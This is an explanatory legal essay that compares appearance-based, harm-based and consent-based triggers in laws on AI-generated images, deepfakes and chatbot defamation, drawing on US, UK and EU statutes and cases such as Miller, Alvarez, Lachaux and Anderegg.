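# Appearance-based and harm-based triggers in rules governing AI outputs

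## What a trigger is and the law it is borrowed from

Some of the text, images, audio and video that generative AI systems produce is unlawful, or would be if a person had made it by hand. Lawmakers, courts and the companies that run these systems have to decide which outputs their rules should cover. Most of their rules adapt older law on obscenity, defamation and child sexual abuse material (CSAM, called "child pornography" in older statutes), as well as newer law on deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

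A rule governing AI outputs needs a trigger, which is the fact that must be present before the rule applies. With an appearance-based trigger, that fact is what the output looks like, regardless of its origin or effects. With a harm-based trigger, it is harm to a real person, and someone must prove the harm or at least show that it was intended or likely.

Congress wrote an appearance-based trigger in 1996, when it extended the federal ban on CSAM to any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. A prosecutor could prove that element from the picture alone. (The Supreme Court struck the wording down in 2002, as a federal appeals court recounted in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026, LAW.co text).) Colorado's stalking statute, which came before the Supreme Court in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), has a harm-based trigger. One clause makes it a crime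 to communicate repeatedly with someone in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress. However menacing the messages look, the clause applies only if the recipient actually suffers such distress. The recipient in that case, a local musician, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances.

Many recent deepfake laws use a third design, an identity-and-consent trigger. They apply when an output depicts an identifiable person in a stated way, such as nude, without that person's consent, and nobody has to prove harm.

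### The other parts of a rule

A trigger is one part of a rule, and arguments about AI outputs often wrongly blame the trigger for what another part does. For example, the Texas age-verification law that the Supreme Court of the United States upheld in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) binds commercial entities that publish websites. Its trigger is that more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors, which an official can judge by looking at the site. The required state of mind is knowledge. The sanction is an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day, with up to $250,000 more if minors get access as a result. A legislature could keep that trigger but also bind search engines, punish carelessness, and send offenders to prison.

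A rule about an AI output could bind more kinds of parties than a rule about a magazine: the user who wrote the prompt, anyone else who shared the result, the platform that carried it, or the developer (in EU law, the "provider") that built the model. Some laws, called tool rules, regulate the making, selling or running of the model or application rather than individual outputs.

The trigger is most easily confused with the speaker's state of mind. The justices kept the two separate in *Counterman*. Whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the person who receives them, but whether the state may punish the speaker depends on what he understood. "Obscenity is obscenity, whatever the purveyor's mental state," Justice Kagan wrote for the majority, though a seller can be punished only if he was aware of the character of what he sold. For threats, the Court required recklessness,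 meaning the state must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The Court wanted to limit the chilling effect, since people who fear a mistaken prosecution, or just its cost, hold back lawful speech. The majority acknowledged that some real threats will go unpunished as a result because nobody can prove what the speaker thought.

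A chatbot's output fits this scheme awkwardly because it may have no human author. A court looking for knowledge or carelessness therefore has to examine the user or the company.

### Four test outputs

Four outputs will serve throughout as tests of the competing designs:

- A: a photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist.
- B: a realistic nude of a real adult, which someone made without that adult's consent and labelled as AI.
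- C: a chatbot's false statement that a named person has a conviction for fraud.
- D: a parody video with a candidate's cloned voice.

The image of the nonexistent child (A) has no identifiable victim. It may be indistinguishable from the record of a crime, but no such crime took place, and nobody can be named as the person harmed under a harm-based rule. In one such case, prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of these images and sent some to a minor. They concede that the images in the charges depict no actual child. The charges all involve the same kind of image and differ only in the conduct alleged. In August 2026 the appeals court in *Anderegg* held that the First Amendment barred the charge of possessing obscene images at home, while the charges of producing them, distributing them and transferring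 them to a minor went forward.

The labelled nude (B) deceives nobody, but many people think deception is the only thing wrong with a deepfake. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of those, 94.7% described deepfakes as deceptive, while 16.7% discussed uses that were open about being artificial (a paper could do both). Only 5.9% covered wholly invented people, the category that includes the nonexistent child. A language model classified the papers and the researchers checked 120 inconsistent cases by hand, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between 94.7% and 16.7% is too wide for small errors to matter. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes deception part of the definition, requiring a deepfake to be plausible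 enough to create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". A law that copied this wording would not cover a clearly labelled nude, though the person in it is just as exposed.

The false claim of a fraud conviction (C) reads like an accurate sentence from a court report, so it does not resemble anything prohibited. It is wrongful because it is false, and no one can tell that from the sentence alone.

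The parody (D) works only if the audience recognises the candidate, so a rule against convincing imitation will prohibit satire along with fraud, and good satire is more likely to be caught. The parody is also political speech, and *Counterman* places political dissent at the core of what the First Amendment protects. A harm-based rule is also problematic, because much legitimate political speech is intended to damage a candidate's standing.

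### Unprotected speech and the Miller test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but American courts generally let governments punish speech in a short list of historic categories, including obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, true threats and speech integral to crime. A ban that stays inside these categories faces only rational-basis review, which a law passes if any conceivable facts would make it reasonable. CSAM of real children is a separate category, whether or not it is obscene, because producing it abuses a child.

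For sexual material the boundary is the test that the Supreme Court of the United States laid down in *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had mailed five unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. The Court used the case to replace a 1966 formula under which prosecutors had to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", a negative that the majority thought virtually impossible to establish. Since then a work has been obscene only if all three of these hold:

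1. The average person, applying the community standards of the day, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work depicts or describes sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors may judge prurience and offensiveness by local standards, and there is no national standard. Obscenity is an appearance-based trigger because a jury examines the work and need not look for a victim. The trigger is narrow, since even an explicit and offensive picture is protected if it belongs to a work of serious value. Some images of nonexistent children (A) will meet all three parts of the test, but a jury has to decide that work by work. The labelled nude (B) will often fail the second part,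 because nudity without sexual conduct is not enough. The test does not apply to the false conviction or the parody, because neither is sexual.

### Defamation

Defamation is the usual American example of speech that loses protection because of what it does to someone. In *Healey v. New England Newspapers, Inc* (1987), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island set out the standard elements. The plaintiff must prove a false and defamatory statement about him or her; unprivileged publication to a third party; at least negligence by the publisher; and damages, unless the statement is actionable without proof of special harm. Harm-based law therefore sometimes presumes a loss instead of requiring evidence of one. The list comes from a restatement of tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, whose members approved a draft replacement in 2026. The new *Restatement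 of the Law Third, Torts* likewise opens with the elements and gives fault its own section.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person can generally succeed by proving negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official or public figure has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court reasoned that some falsehoods must go unpunished so that speakers will risk saying true things. English law generally does not require a claimant to prove that the publisher was at fault.

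A Georgia court has applied these elements in a case similar to the false conviction (C). According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost on almost every element. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because the journalist knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen the disclaimers, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had fallen below the care of a reasonable publisher, let alone acted with actual malice, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

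The judge rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself, because this would make developers liable for every mistake, no matter how careful they had been. This reasoning could matter in later cases. The rest of the reasoning depends on unusually weak facts and does not settle what happens when a landlord or an employer reads the false statement and believes it.

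### Strict scrutiny and overbreadth

The government can regulate protected speech, but a law that targets it for its content must usually survive strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally get intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

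The choice between these standards often decides the case. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law against posting material harmful to minors on commercial websites. It left the law blocked because the government had not ruled out that filtering software at home would protect children equally well. *Paxton*, in 2025, involved a similar concern about children and a similar argument about filters, but the majority applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law, six to three. The justices wrote that strict scrutiny works only if almost no law survives it. An appearance-based ban on AI images regulates content nearly by definition, so its drafters have a strong reason to keep it within an existing category, most obviously obscenity.

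A law that restricts speech can also be struck down for overbreadth. A defendant in a speech case can argue that the law would be unconstitutional if applied to other people, even if the charge against him is valid, which defendants normally cannot do. As the Supreme Court of the United States explained in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a court will strike down the whole law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". The doctrine protects people whom the law deters from speaking and who therefore never come before a judge. The unlawful applications must be realistic and must far outweigh the lawful ones. Helaman Hansen, who had taken nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through "adult adoption", argued that the ban on encouraging illegal immigration also covered ordinary advocacy. The Court interpreted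 the ban narrowly, as covering only soliciting or assisting specific unlawful acts, and upheld it, noting that Hansen could not identify a single prosecution for protected speech in 70 years.

### Proportionality in Europe and the United Kingdom

European judges instead ask whether a restriction on expression is justified and proportionate. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but permits restrictions that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed aims, which include protecting morals and the reputation or rights of others. The Charter of Fundamental Rights has a comparable test for EU law. In the United Kingdom, where the Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to the Convention, courts usually ask in turn whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim,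 whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the person whose right is limited. If an Act of Parliament fails this test, British judges can declare it incompatible with the Convention, but they cannot strike it down.

In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned a schoolbook with frank advice on sex, the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". It still upheld the publisher's obscenity conviction, leaving national authorities some latitude on questions of morals. An American court would first have asked whether the book was obscene, and if it was not, the prosecution would almost certainly have failed.

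Under proportionality, a European legislature therefore has more room to ban the image of the nonexistent child (A), since it does not have to fit the image into a historic category. It has less room to restrict the parody (D), because the Strasbourg court allows few restrictions on political debate. For the labelled nude (B), a judge would weigh the maker's freedom of expression against the depicted person's right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, and could rule for that person without finding that anyone had been deceived.

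## The case for regulating by appearance

Lawmakers have used appearance-based triggers mostly against CSAM, and their statutes differ in how closely an image must resemble a photograph of a real child. Some apply to anything that "appears to be" such a photograph. Stricter ones apply only if an ordinary viewer could not tell the image from a real photograph. The loosest cover any depiction, including cartoons, but also require the image to be obscene or close to it.

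### "Appears to be"

In 1996, Congress extended federal law beyond pictures of actual children with the Child Pornography Prevention Act. The Department of Justice's brief defending the Act before the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2001) lists the Act's four definitions of child pornography. Nobody in that case contested two of them: pictures made using a real minor, and morphed images, in which someone has altered a picture of an identifiable minor to put that minor in a sexual scene. The other two were the "appears to be" clause and a clause on any picture advertised or presented in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor in sexual conduct.

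Shepard Liu (2007), in *Ashcroft, Virtual Child Pornography and First Amendment Jurisprudence*, points out that the "appears to be" wording covered pornography with young-looking adults as well as computer graphics. Distributors of pornography with young-looking adults had a defence if they had not marketed it as showing minors and every performer was an adult. But the defence required actual performers, so it was unavailable to anyone who had generated the whole image.

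The British Parliament had passed a similar rule two years earlier, in 1994, when it extended the *Protection of Children Act 1978* to cover the "pseudo-photograph". The Act makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph of a child. Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". Whether the person in it counts as a child is a separate test, which also depends on "the impression conveyed".

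The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main prosecuting authority in England and Wales, has turned the definition into a working test. In *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the CPS tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If so, they should charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph, and a high-quality AI-generated image can qualify. The guidance adds that people can alter real photographs to look AI-generated, and that the law is the same however an image is made.

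The test excludes crude work. In *Goodland v DPP*, the defendant had sellotaped a piece of a nude photograph onto a picture of a girl of about ten. The law firm Swan Turton explains in *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo photograph* that the result was not a pseudo-photograph. Digital composites do qualify. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* describes *R v Jaycock* (2024), which involved pseudo-photographs combining children's faces with adult bodies. The 1978 Act also covers tracings and other images derived from a photograph, even if they no longer look like one, so it would cover a photograph that software has turned into a cartoon. On this point, English law does depend on where an image came from.

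### Indistinguishable to an ordinary viewer

Congress rewrote the American definition of child pornography in 2003, after the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording. *Definitions for chapter*, govinfo's official text of section 2256 of the federal criminal code, now defines it to include a digital or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. "Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary person viewing the image "would conclude that the depiction is of an actual minor". Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, even lifelike ones, do not count.

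The change was smaller than it looks, because the Department of Justice had already told the Court that "appears to be" meant "virtually indistinguishable" from an unretouched photograph and excluded drawings and cartoons. Congress put that reading into the statute. It also dropped the "conveys the impression" clause and narrowed the conduct covered. Simulated intercourse in a generated image now counts only if it is lascivious and shows someone's genitals, breast or pubic area, so a scene that only implies sex between teenagers falls outside the definition.

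The provision on morphed images survived. It requires a prosecutor to show that the minor is recognisable as an actual person, but not to prove the minor's identity. Congress later reused the word "indistinguishable" when it defined a "digital forgery", its term for a sexual deepfake of a real person.

### Any depiction, drawings included

In the same 2003 law, Congress created a separate offence that does cover drawings. The official text of section 1466A, govinfo's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting". A prosecutor can prove either that the image depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it appears to show a minor in one of a shorter list of acts, such as intercourse or sadistic abuse, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific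 value. The second option uses only the last part of the *Miller* test, so a jury need not find the image prurient or patently offensive.

Section 1466A states that the minor in the image need not exist, but its penalties are the same as those under the main CSAM statute. The possession charge that Steven Anderegg defeated came under this section, as Judge Lee (2026) recounts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*.

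The nearest British equivalent is the offence of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child, in section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The image has to meet three conditions:

1. It is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that someone produced it "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal".
2. It focuses on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of a list of sexual acts.
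3. It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

Section 65 of the same Act extends the offence to images of an "imaginary child" and leaves photographs and pseudo-photographs to the 1978 Act. The law gives serious work some protection. According to the Explanatory Notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a jury must judge an image from a series in the context of that series, so a picture that would be pornographic alone may be lawful as part of a story. The Act also exempts films certified by the British Board of Film Classification, but not scenes extracted from them for sexual purposes.

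The maximum sentence for possessing such a drawing is three years, against five for an indecent photograph. The Home Office gave its reasons in a 2007 consultation, which the legal scholar Suzanne Ost discusses in *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (2010). Drawings do not harm real children as photographs of abuse do, so the government set a lower penalty and required prosecutors to prove that a drawing is obscene, while a photograph need only be indecent. American prosecutors must also prove that a drawing is obscene or worthless. In both countries, the prosecution has to prove more about an image's content the less it looks like a photograph.

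### How a court applies the tests

Under all these tests, whoever decides the facts, usually a jury, also decides the question of appearance. For the 1996 wording, the Department of Justice proposed a "reasonable unsuspecting viewer", someone who has not been warned that the picture may be artificial. The 2003 definition uses an "ordinary person" instead and does not specify whether this person knows, perhaps from a label, that software made the image. The British statutes name no viewer, and the jury relies on its own impression of the image. According to the CPS, whether a photograph is indecent is an objective question, so jurors should not simply apply their own taste, and the photographer's motive is irrelevant.

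An invented person has no date of birth, so their age can only be judged by appearance. Under both British statutes, a figure counts as a child if the predominant impression is of a child, even if some physical characteristics are adult. Neither side can call an expert to testify about age. In *R v Land*, which *The Independent* reported, the court reasoned that children reach puberty at different times and that a jury is as well placed as a paediatrician to judge the person in the picture. The argument is stronger for a generated image because there is no child for a doctor to examine.

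An American jury also starts from physical characteristics. If these are inconclusive, it can consider how the defendant described, displayed or advertised the image. The Department of Justice expected this to give a clear answer in "the vast majority of cases", and for prepubescent children it probably does. A generated figure who could be 16 or 20 is harder to judge, and has no true age to check the verdict against.

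The prosecution must prove what the defendant did and that he had some knowledge, but it does not have to find a victim, explain how the defendant made the image, or show that anyone suffered a loss. The Department of Justice accepted that a person who honestly believes that a reasonable viewer would not see a minor "must be acquitted". English law is stricter. A possessor must know that he has the images, but the prosecution need not prove that he knew they were indecent. He has a defence if he had not seen them and had no reason to suspect that they were indecent.

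The Crown Prosecution Service reports that defendants at trial usually deny having made or possessed the images and do not dispute what they show. Prosecutors decide on charges from a police description and look at the images only in exceptional cases.

### Why governments defend this design

Supporters of these laws argue that the images cause harm. They want the legislature to decide once that a whole class of images is dangerous, so that courts need not decide it for each picture. Shepard Liu distinguishes the direct harm to a child in a picture from the indirect harm to other children whom the picture helps someone abuse. An image that shows no real child does no direct harm, so the case for banning it has to depend on indirect harm.

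In 2001, the Department of Justice argued for regulating sexual images of children by their appearance. It said that abusers show these images to other children to persuade them that the conduct is normal, and that a realistic generated image works as well as a photograph. The department compared the images to burglary tools, which a state can ban before anyone breaks into a house. It also argued that the images stimulate abusers, and that collectors trade generated images for real ones, which keeps up demand for new abuse.

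The supporting evidence was mostly testimony from clinicians and police. One psychologist told the Senate that about a third of the molesters in his practice had used child pornography to seduce children. A Los Angeles police unit found that more than 20% of 320 cases over ten years involved it. These figures predate realistic image generators, so they must mostly concern photographs of real children. They show that some abusers used such material, but not how much abuse would have happened without it.

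The British government has made similar claims with little more research to support them. When it proposed the prohibited-image offence in 2007, it said that drawings could help abusers groom children and could reinforce their feelings towards children. It conceded, in a passage that Ost quotes, that it was "unaware of any specific research" into a link with offending, and cited the views of police and child-welfare organisations instead. Ost accepts that making and distributing such images spreads harmful attitudes, but finds it very hard to justify punishing someone who only possesses a wholly invented image.

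By 2026 the government had more evidence to cite. It states in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children, that the imagery normalises abuse, and that its volume could make real victims harder to identify. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs the British hotline for reporting CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the factsheet implies a total of about 13 the year before. But much of the factsheet's evidence concerns real children. One example is a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A rule limited to identifiable children would cover images of those victims, so they add little to the case for banning images that depict no real child.

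A separate argument is that appearance-based rules are easy to apply. In *Non-Photographic Visual Depictions*, its response to the 2007 consultation, the IWF reported that its staff had been able to apply the government's proposed threshold to a sample of images found online, though it asked for clarification of what would count as a work of art. It supported a separate offence for drawings partly because police had found a suspect with only drawings and cartoons and, with no offence to charge, could neither prosecute him nor keep the material. The IWF answered "No comment" when asked whether a ban was justified without research into the images' effects.

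Under an appearance-based trigger, prosecutors also don't have to prove how an image was made. The Department of Justice warned that if the law covered only images of real children, any defendant could suggest that the child in the picture was generated, and prosecutors might be unable to disprove it.

Software filters can also apply an appearance-based trigger. British police already search seized devices with the Child Abuse Image Database, which stores a hash, a short code calculated from a file, for each image that officers have graded. Once three police forces have separately given an image the same grade, nobody needs to look at it again in later cases. According to the government's factsheet, scanning a phone for known images at the border takes about 15 seconds. The scan cannot find newly generated images because they are not yet in the database. A filter for AI outputs therefore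 has to classify the picture itself. Software can attempt this if the rule depends on something visible, but it cannot determine from a picture whether a particular person will suffer because of it.

Lawmakers can also reuse a visual definition in other laws. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in July 2026, makes it an offence to make or possess a generator of child sexual abuse images. Parliament could refer to the existing definitions of pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, so it did not need a new one.

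The Department of Justice thought the burden on lawful speech was tiny, because an artist with a serious reason to depict the subject could draw it, cast adults who look young, or leave the sexual conduct out of the frame. This reasoning is fair for a law that covers only images indistinguishable from photographs. It does not work for section 1466A or the prohibited-image offence, under which the drawing may itself be a crime. Artists subject to these laws have to rely on the requirements about obscenity, value or purpose, which are much less predictable than a rule that exempts every drawing.

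### How the design decides the four test outputs

These laws are meant to cover images like that of the nonexistent child (A). In England it is a pseudo-photograph, and the prosecution need only show that it is indecent. In the United States it fits the wording of the 2003 definition and, if it is obscene, also that of section 1466A, although the First Amendment limits prosecutors' use of both provisions.

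None of these statutes covers the labelled nude (B) if the adult in it looks like an adult. A legislature could write a wider rule against realistic nudes, but a nude the person agreed to can look exactly like one they never knew about, so the rule would have to ban both or permit both. A label might even put the image outside an "indistinguishable" test.

An appearance-based trigger does not catch the false claim of a fraud conviction (C). A filter could block every statement that a named person has a criminal record, but it would also block accurate court reporting.

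A rule against convincing imitations of real voices would cover the parody (D). A legislature could keep the parody lawful by requiring a label instead of banning the clip, though a disclaimer at the start may spoil the joke.

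## The case for regulating by proven harm

Under a harm-based trigger, a court must consider an output's effect on a real person, not only the output itself. These laws differ in what someone must prove about the harm. Some apply only if harm happened, others apply if it was likely or intended, and a few let the court presume it.

A statute can use the word "harm" without requiring anyone to prove it. The Texas law in *Paxton* covers sexual material "harmful to minors". Eidelman (2025), one of the lawyers who challenged the law, explains in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that the phrase only names a category, defined by a version of the *Miller* test as material that is prurient, offensive and worthless for minors. Texas does not have to show that the material hurt any child, so the trigger is appearance-based.

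### Harm that happened

In England and Wales, a statement is defamatory under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 only if publishing it "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A business must show that the harm has caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019). In early 2014, several newspapers published allegations that Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer, had been violent towards his wife and had taken their son from her without justification. When he sued, the newspapers argued that he had to prove serious harm as a fact. Lachaux argued that he had to show only that words of that kind tend to cause serious harm, a test close to the traditional approach to libel. The court agreed with the newspapers about the law. Lord Sumption reasoned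 that "has caused" refers to the consequences of publication, and that a court can establish those only from the statement's actual impact.

Lachaux still won, because the court let him prove the impact by inference, without testimony from any reader who thought less of him. The trial judge had relied on the scale of publication, the gravity of the allegations, evidence that at least one person in the UK who knew Lachaux had seen them, and the likelihood that others who knew him or would later meet him had seen them too.

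The decision matters most for statements with a small or sceptical audience. Lord Sumption gave the example of a grave allegation that reaches only a few people, or people who do not believe it. Traditionally those facts could reduce the damages but did not make the words less defamatory, whereas now they can defeat the claim. A chatbot's answer to a single user is often in this position. But Wilson, Campbell and colleagues (2024) note in *Defamation Act 2013* that the Court of Appeal in *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023) refused to discount the harm merely because the publisher's followers might already have thought badly of the claimant.

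### Harm that was likely

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) requires every EU country except Denmark to criminalise some sexual deepfakes. The offence applies when someone produces or alters material that makes a person appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities" and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent. The conduct must also be "likely to cause serious harm to that person".

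Suppose a student makes a video that appears to show a classmate having sex, and posts it in a group chat for the whole school. According to the directive's preamble, a court can infer the likelihood of serious harm from objective circumstances, which here could include the realism of the video and an audience that knows the classmate. The prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that the classmate became ill or stopped attending school. If the student had kept the video on a laptop and never shared it, the offence would not apply.

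According to the preamble, the harm condition is meant to limit the EU-wide minimum to the most serious cases. National legislatures can go further, and they have until 14 June 2027 to comply (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/1385*, 2024). Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's organisation, reported that France, Germany and Spain already had specific offences, while some other countries still relied on general privacy or defamation law.

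### Harm that was intended

Article 7(d) of the same directive covers publishing someone's personal data online, without consent, in order to incite others to cause that person physical or serious psychological harm. A user who has a chatbot compile a journalist's home address and daily routine, then posts the result with a call to attack her, has committed the offence even if nobody acts on it, but someone who posts the address carelessly has not, even if an attack follows.

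*The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) describes one of the first laws on political deepfakes, which Texas passed in 2019. The law makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The prosecutor does not have to show that the video changed any votes.

The speaker's state of mind triggers these laws, so they are hard to apply when a chatbot produces something damaging unprompted.

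### Harm that a court presumes

In *Lachaux*, Lord Sumption also described the older English rule. The law presumed that every libel, and a few kinds of spoken accusation such as an accusation of crime, had harmed the claimant's reputation, and the defendant could not rebut the presumption. One reason was that a libel can resurface years later, and the claimant then needs to point to an award large enough to convince a bystander that the libel was false.

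American courts inherited the presumption of harm for the gravest accusations, including crime and professional unfitness, and the Supreme Court has since restricted it. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court limited presumed damages to plaintiffs who prove actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), it declined to apply that limit to statements on purely private matters. A credit agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont contractor was bankrupt, after a teenage employee mistook a former worker's bankruptcy petition for the firm's. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Court let the award stand. The lead opinion's rationale was that proof of loss is often impossible even when serious harm is all but certain.

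In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the English Court of Appeal threw out a Saudi claimant's libel claim over an article that had reached five people in England and Wales, because too little was at stake.

Presumed harm is the closest of the four to an appearance-based trigger, because a court can often apply the presumption based on the words alone. But the statement must still be about a real person, and in American law the plaintiff must generally prove that it is false.

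### What the *Alvarez* decision requires

The constitutional argument for harm-based triggers depends heavily on the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, falsely told a meeting that he was a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to lie about military decorations, with up to a year in prison if the lie concerned that medal. The government argued that false statements have no value in themselves, and that the Constitution protects them only as far as necessary to avoid deterring true ones.

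Six justices voted to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, though no single opinion had a majority. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, conceded that the Court had often called falsehoods worthless, but only in cases about defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm", meaning an injury that the law recognises. The Act, he wrote, "targets falsity and nothing more". If the government could punish speech for falsity alone, he argued, it could compile a list of subjects on which lying is a crime, with no clear limit.

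When Kennedy applied strict scrutiny, he accepted that protecting the integrity of military honours was a legitimate and important aim, but he required the government to show a direct causal link between lies like Alvarez's and damage to that integrity. The government appealed to common sense instead, and seemed to concede that one isolated lie would do no damage. Kennedy also thought that other people's speech had already countered the lie, since the press had exposed Alvarez and people had ridiculed him online.

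Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a less demanding test and reached the same result. In his concurrence, reproduced on FindLaw, he found that almost no existing laws prohibit lying without some further limit. Fraud typically requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss. Other laws cover only lies that are especially likely to do harm, or lies told in settings where harm is likely. Breyer suggested that Congress could write a narrower law with similar limits. In 2013 Congress limited the crime to lying about one's service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez*. Even the three dissenters argued from harm. Justice Alito thought that the lies injured genuine medal holders and their families, and that the Constitution does not protect falsehoods that "inflict real harm and serve no legitimate interest".

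*Alvarez* does not require proof in every case that a particular person was harmed. Kennedy's opinion left in place the laws against perjury and impersonating officials, although a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone lost money. Those lies damage the courts and the government. Stewart and Littau found that courts have since upheld convictions for impersonating a US marshal and a member of Congress.

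Laws against political lies have done much worse in court. Two federal appeals courts and the highest court of Massachusetts have struck them down. A Minnesota law covered only knowing or reckless falsehoods about ballot questions, not honest mistakes, but the court still found it unnecessary and too broad. The court also noted that anyone could file a complaint late in a campaign, and that the complaint would make news before an official had looked at it.

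### Why civil-liberties groups want a victim

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. American civil-liberties groups apply much the same idea to AI. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, argues in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that liability belongs to the person who commits the wrong, whatever instrument they used: "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard". FIRE accepts that existing law may have gaps, but wants legislators to fill them with narrow rules about conduct. It objected to a Virginia bill on political deepfakes because, it said, the bill was not limited to fraudulent or defamatory speech.

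Requiring prosecutors to show that someone was hurt also gives them fewer opportunities to prosecute selectively. Breyer worried that a government free to prosecute falsehood would choose its targets, for example by charging a pacifist who poses as a war hero while ignoring similar lies from other political groups.

A harm test leaves most fiction, satire and private imagination alone without needing exceptions for them. A novelist who has a chatbot write the confession of an invented senator has injured nobody. Under an appearance-based rule, the novelist needs an exemption for serious work and has to persuade a jury that the work qualifies. Such a rule would also need an exemption for private use. Kennedy objected that the Stolen Valor Act extended to whispered conversations at home, and Breyer noted that lies can comfort the sick. Under defamation law, nobody can sue over a false statement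 that its author shows to no one.

Supporters add that harm-based rules do not go out of date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in 2018 that American law had long dealt with doctored photographs and could deal with deepfakes on the same principles. Extortion law applies when someone demands money to suppress a deepfake, and harassment law applies when someone uses one to harass. For other cases, the EFF pointed to false light, a claim for portraying someone to the public in a misleading and highly offensive way. A law that names a technology or format may not cover later ones. The Texas offence covers only video, so it does not apply to a robocall in a candidate's cloned voice. A law limited to AI-generated media would not have covered the 2019 clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in which ordinary editing made her speech sound slurred.

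This argument is convincing about what existing law covers but less convincing about how well that law works. A person may have a legal claim that is too expensive to pursue or too hard to prove. Congress, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, and the British Parliament both decided that existing law was not enough for intimate images.

Harm-based rules work best on outputs that look innocent. A forged reference, a false medical history or a message in a relative's cloned voice asking for money does not look unlawful. A Lawfare article on claims against AI products lists false endorsement, defamation, fraud and impersonation among the claims plaintiffs can already bring. None of these requires the output to resemble a prohibited kind of material.

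### Harm without a claimant

This design works least well for harms that are spread thinly over many people or arrive late. In *Alvarez*, the government argued unsuccessfully that false medal claims dilute the value of real medals. That may well be true of thousands of lies together even if no single lie makes a difference, in which case testing each lie separately will never reveal the harm.

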